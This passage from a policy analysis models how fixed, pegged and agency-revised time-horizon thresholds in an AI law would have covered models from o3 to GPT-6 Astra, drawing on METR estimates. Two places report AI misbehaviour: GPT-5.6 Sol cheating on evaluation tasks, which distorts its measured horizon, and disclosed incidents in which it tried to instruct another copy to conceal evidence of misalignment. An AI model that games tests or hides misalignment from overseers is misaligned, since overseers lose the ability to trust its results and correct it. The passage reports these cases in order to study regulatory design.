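| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | – |
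| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (uncertain) | Beyond the range METR could measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11.3 hours (uncertain) | 5 to 40 hours; 71 or over 270 hours if cheating is scored differently |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About 40 hours (uncertain) | A rounded figure from press reports |

The estimates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision. They may be a little high because they predate METR's March correction to its curve-fitting. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates GPT-5.6 Sol's public release to 9 July. The GPT-6 Astra figure is the "work week" that Faisal repeats from coverage of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

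### Which models each version covers

The simplest assumption about the agency's decisions is that at each review it sets the threshold at half the longest horizon METR has published, the same target as the peg.

| In force from | Longest horizon at that date | Fixed | Pegged | Agency-revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
| September 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 8 hours | 1 h 47 min | 8 hours |
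| March 2026 | About 12 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| September 2026 | At least 16 hours (uncertain) | 8 hours | At least 8 hours (uncertain) | 6 hours |

Comparing these thresholds with the models gives the following coverage up to November 2026.

| Model | Fixed | Pegged | Agency-revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Never | April 2025 to February 2026 | Never |
| GPT-5 | Never | August 2025 to February 2026 | Never |
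| Claude Opus 4.5 | Never | November 2025 to February 2026 | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | Never | December 2025 to August 2026 | From September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | From February 2026, uncertain since September | From February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Never | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | From April 2026 | From April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | From July 2026 (uncertain) | From July 2026 (uncertain) | From July 2026 (uncertain) |
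| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | By November 2026 | By November 2026 |

The fixed version covers no model for its first eleven months, so a legislature that wanted reports on the leading models of 2025 would have received none. The law would still have worked as intended if the legislature believed that serious danger begins at an eight-hour time horizon.

The pegged version covers every record-setting model from its release. But the longest horizon more than tripled between September 2025 and March 2026, so o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would all have stopped being covered on the same day. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 had been out for about three months. METR first published a horizon for it on 19 December, so the regulator would have had ten weeks to act on that measurement. GPT-5.4 then fell 18 minutes short of the six-hour threshold.

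The peg's first value, 30 minutes, is at the top of the range in which Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from well below the threshold to above it.

The agency made its first decision in March 2026, lowering its threshold from eight hours to six because half the longest horizon was then six hours. The change took effect in September, when the longest horizon was at least 16 hours. Perversely, its only effect was to bring in GPT-5.2 and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex (6.5 hours), long after both had fallen behind.

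If the agency had instead allowed for growth during the six months' notice, using METR's doubling time of 131 days, it would have expected a frontier of about 32 hours in September 2026 and set the threshold at 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra would have been covered, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have become exempt. Claude Mythos Preview's status would have been unclear, since its estimate of "at least 16 hours" puts it at the threshold or above. The agency's forecasting method therefore matters about as much as its choice of target.

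### How much depends on the measurements

The start date of the fixed version depends on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was above eight hours in some of METR's own checks and below it in others. METR estimates that 80% of its guessed task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of that size tend to inflate the estimated lengths of the longest tasks. Correcting for them might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

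| Method | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Above 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | Yes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours | Yes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | About 8.4 hours (4.8 to 12) | Uncertain |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | No |

If Claude Opus 4.6 was below eight hours, the law would first have covered Claude Mythos Preview, two months later. Counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would put GPT-5.2 at 8.4 to 9.7 hours and start the law's coverage in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would still fall just short of eight hours. Across these estimates, coverage starts between December 2025 and April 2026, so even large measurement errors move the date by only a couple of months.

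The pegged version is more sensitive to errors in the top model's horizon. If that horizon had been measured only on private tasks, the threshold in March 2026 would have been about 3.6 hours instead of six. The law would still have covered Claude Opus 4.5, and would also have covered GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (5 hours 50 minutes).

The recalculation date could also have changed the result. On 1 March 2026, METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was still about 14.5 hours, which would have set the threshold at 7.25 hours and exempted GPT-5.2. METR corrected the error in its method two days later, but GPT-5.2 would have stayed exempt until September unless the statute allowed the regulator to reopen the calculation.

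GPT-5.6 Sol could have distorted the peg far more. METR's standard scoring gives it 11.3 hours, so Claude Mythos Preview remains the reference in September 2026. If the regulator discarded the cheating attempts, the reference would be 71 hours and the threshold 35.5. If it counted them as successes, the threshold would be over 135 hours, which would exempt all of GPT-5.6 Sol's competitors, even GPT-6 Astra. The fixed version would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under all three scoring methods, because every estimate is above eight hours.

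A peg also requires an estimate of the best model's time horizon, which METR has not always been able to provide. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. A regulator could still have been fairly confident that Mythos 5's time horizon was above eight hours, but could not have calculated a peg set at half that horizon.

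Later evaluations relied on other kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Its observations date from 23 September, but it did not publish them until 9 November. A peg based only on public information would not have reflected them for almost seven weeks.

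### The same statute to the end of 2028

Suppose the frontier grows smoothly from 40 hours in November 2026, and the agency returns to its simpler rule of setting the threshold at half the longest horizon at each March review. The table gives the results in hours, rounded to two significant figures.

| From | Frontier (3.6 months) | Pegged | Agency-revised | Frontier (7 months) | Pegged | Agency-revised |
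|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 86 | 43 | 6 | 59 | 30 | 6 |
| September 2027 | 270 | 140 | 43 | 110 | 54 | 30 |
| March 2028 | 870 | 440 | 43 | 200 | 98 | 30 |
| September 2028 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 440 | 350 | 180 | 98 |
| December 2028 | 4,900 | 1,400 | 440 | 480 | 180 | 98 |

The fixed threshold stays at eight hours throughout. The gap between it and the pegged threshold is the largest difference between the designs. By the end of 2028, the pegged threshold is about 170 times as high as the fixed one if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 22 times as high if they double every seven months.

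In December 2028, the pegged version covers models that match a record set in roughly the previous seven months at the faster rate, or the previous ten at the slower one. The agency-revised version extends this to about 13 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. The fixed version covers every model that matches a record set since February 2026.

The agency-revised threshold is furthest behind the frontier just before each change. At the end of August 2028, it is still based on a measurement from March 2027. At the faster rate, the frontier is then 64 times the threshold, compared with about six times for the peg just before a recalculation. At the slower rate, the ratios are 12 and just under four.

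The three versions differ in how long they would cover a model with a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which matters for a law concerned with danger. At the faster rate, the frontier reaches that level around July 2027. A developer that releases such a model then would have no duties under the pegged version after March 2028, and none under the agency-revised version after September 2028. At the slower rate, the model appears around February 2028. The pegged version stops covering it that September, but the agency-revised version still covers it at the end of 2028. Under the fixed version, the developer's duties never end at either rate.

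The figures for late 2028 also assume that somebody can measure horizons that long. A horizon of 4,900 hours is about two and a half years of human work. A regulator would have to estimate that horizon to apply the pegged or agency-revised version, but would only have to establish that a model's horizon is above eight hours to apply the fixed version.

### Combining the designs

A statute that combines two designs avoids some of these failures. The table applies three combinations to the same record and growth rates. The pegged trigger and the formula both use half the longest released horizon, with GPT-5.6 Sol scored by METR's standard method.

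| Combination | Threshold in November 2026 | End of 2028 (3.6 months) | End of 2028 (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 40 hours with a pegged trigger below it | Trigger at 8 hours or more, cap at 40 | Trigger at 20, cap at 40 | Trigger at 20, cap at 40 |
| 8 hours, which the agency may lower but not raise | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Formula, and the agency never objects | 8 hours or more | 1,400 hours | 180 hours |
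| Formula, and the agency objects to anything above 40 hours | 8 hours or more | 8 hours or more | 30 hours |

#### A fixed cap with a pegged trigger

The cap fixes the peg's most serious flaw, that it eventually exempts models the legislature considers dangerous. Until late 2026 the trigger works as before, and the regulator gets early information about each leading model. No released model can have a horizon above 40 hours, so the trigger stops rising at 20 hours once developers reach the cap. It then works as a fixed threshold and covers more models as other developers catch up.

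A cap creates a new problem because a product's legality depends on disputed measurements. The best estimate for GPT-6 Astra is at the cap, and the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would put its time horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Under a cap, developers also need a result before release. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart in February 2026, about two months after OpenAI released the model, so a developer in that position might have had to hold back a finished product while it waited.

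#### A threshold the agency may only lower

This combination prevents companies from persuading the agency to relax the law but lets the agency respond to new evidence of danger. For example, METR reports that incidents OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. If the agency had been able to act at once, and this evidence had persuaded it to lower the threshold from eight hours to five in July 2026, the law would have covered eight of the models METR had measured instead of three.

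The drawback is that the agency cannot reverse a mistake. In the main example, it lowers the threshold to six hours in September 2026 for no good reason, and only the legislature can raise it again. The agency also could not raise the threshold to adjust for a new version of the test that gives higher results, so the statute would need an exception for changes in the measurement method.

If the purpose is to follow a few leading models, the combination still has the main weakness of a fixed threshold. By the end of 2028, the frontier time horizon would be 80 to 800 times the six-hour threshold.

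#### A formula the agency can block

Under this design, the threshold rises automatically every six months unless the agency objects. The threshold no longer goes out of date when the agency does nothing, and the agency can still block an absurd result. In September 2026, it could have kept the threshold at six hours by rejecting a jump to 135 hours that was based on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

But if the agency lacked the staff to examine the measurement in time to object, the jump would take effect and almost every model would be exempt. Companies would also have a reason to lobby against each objection, and developers could not fully rely on the formula when making plans.

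If the agency can only block increases, slower progress can also lead to a higher threshold. Suppose the agency will not accept a threshold above 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the formula gives 43 hours in March 2027, the agency blocks the increase, and the threshold stays near eight hours. If horizons double every seven months, the formula gives 30 hours, which the agency accepts. It then blocks the next increase, to 54 hours, so the threshold stays at 30, almost four times as high as with faster progress. Letting the agency substitute a smaller increase would avoid this, since it could choose 40 hours in both cases.
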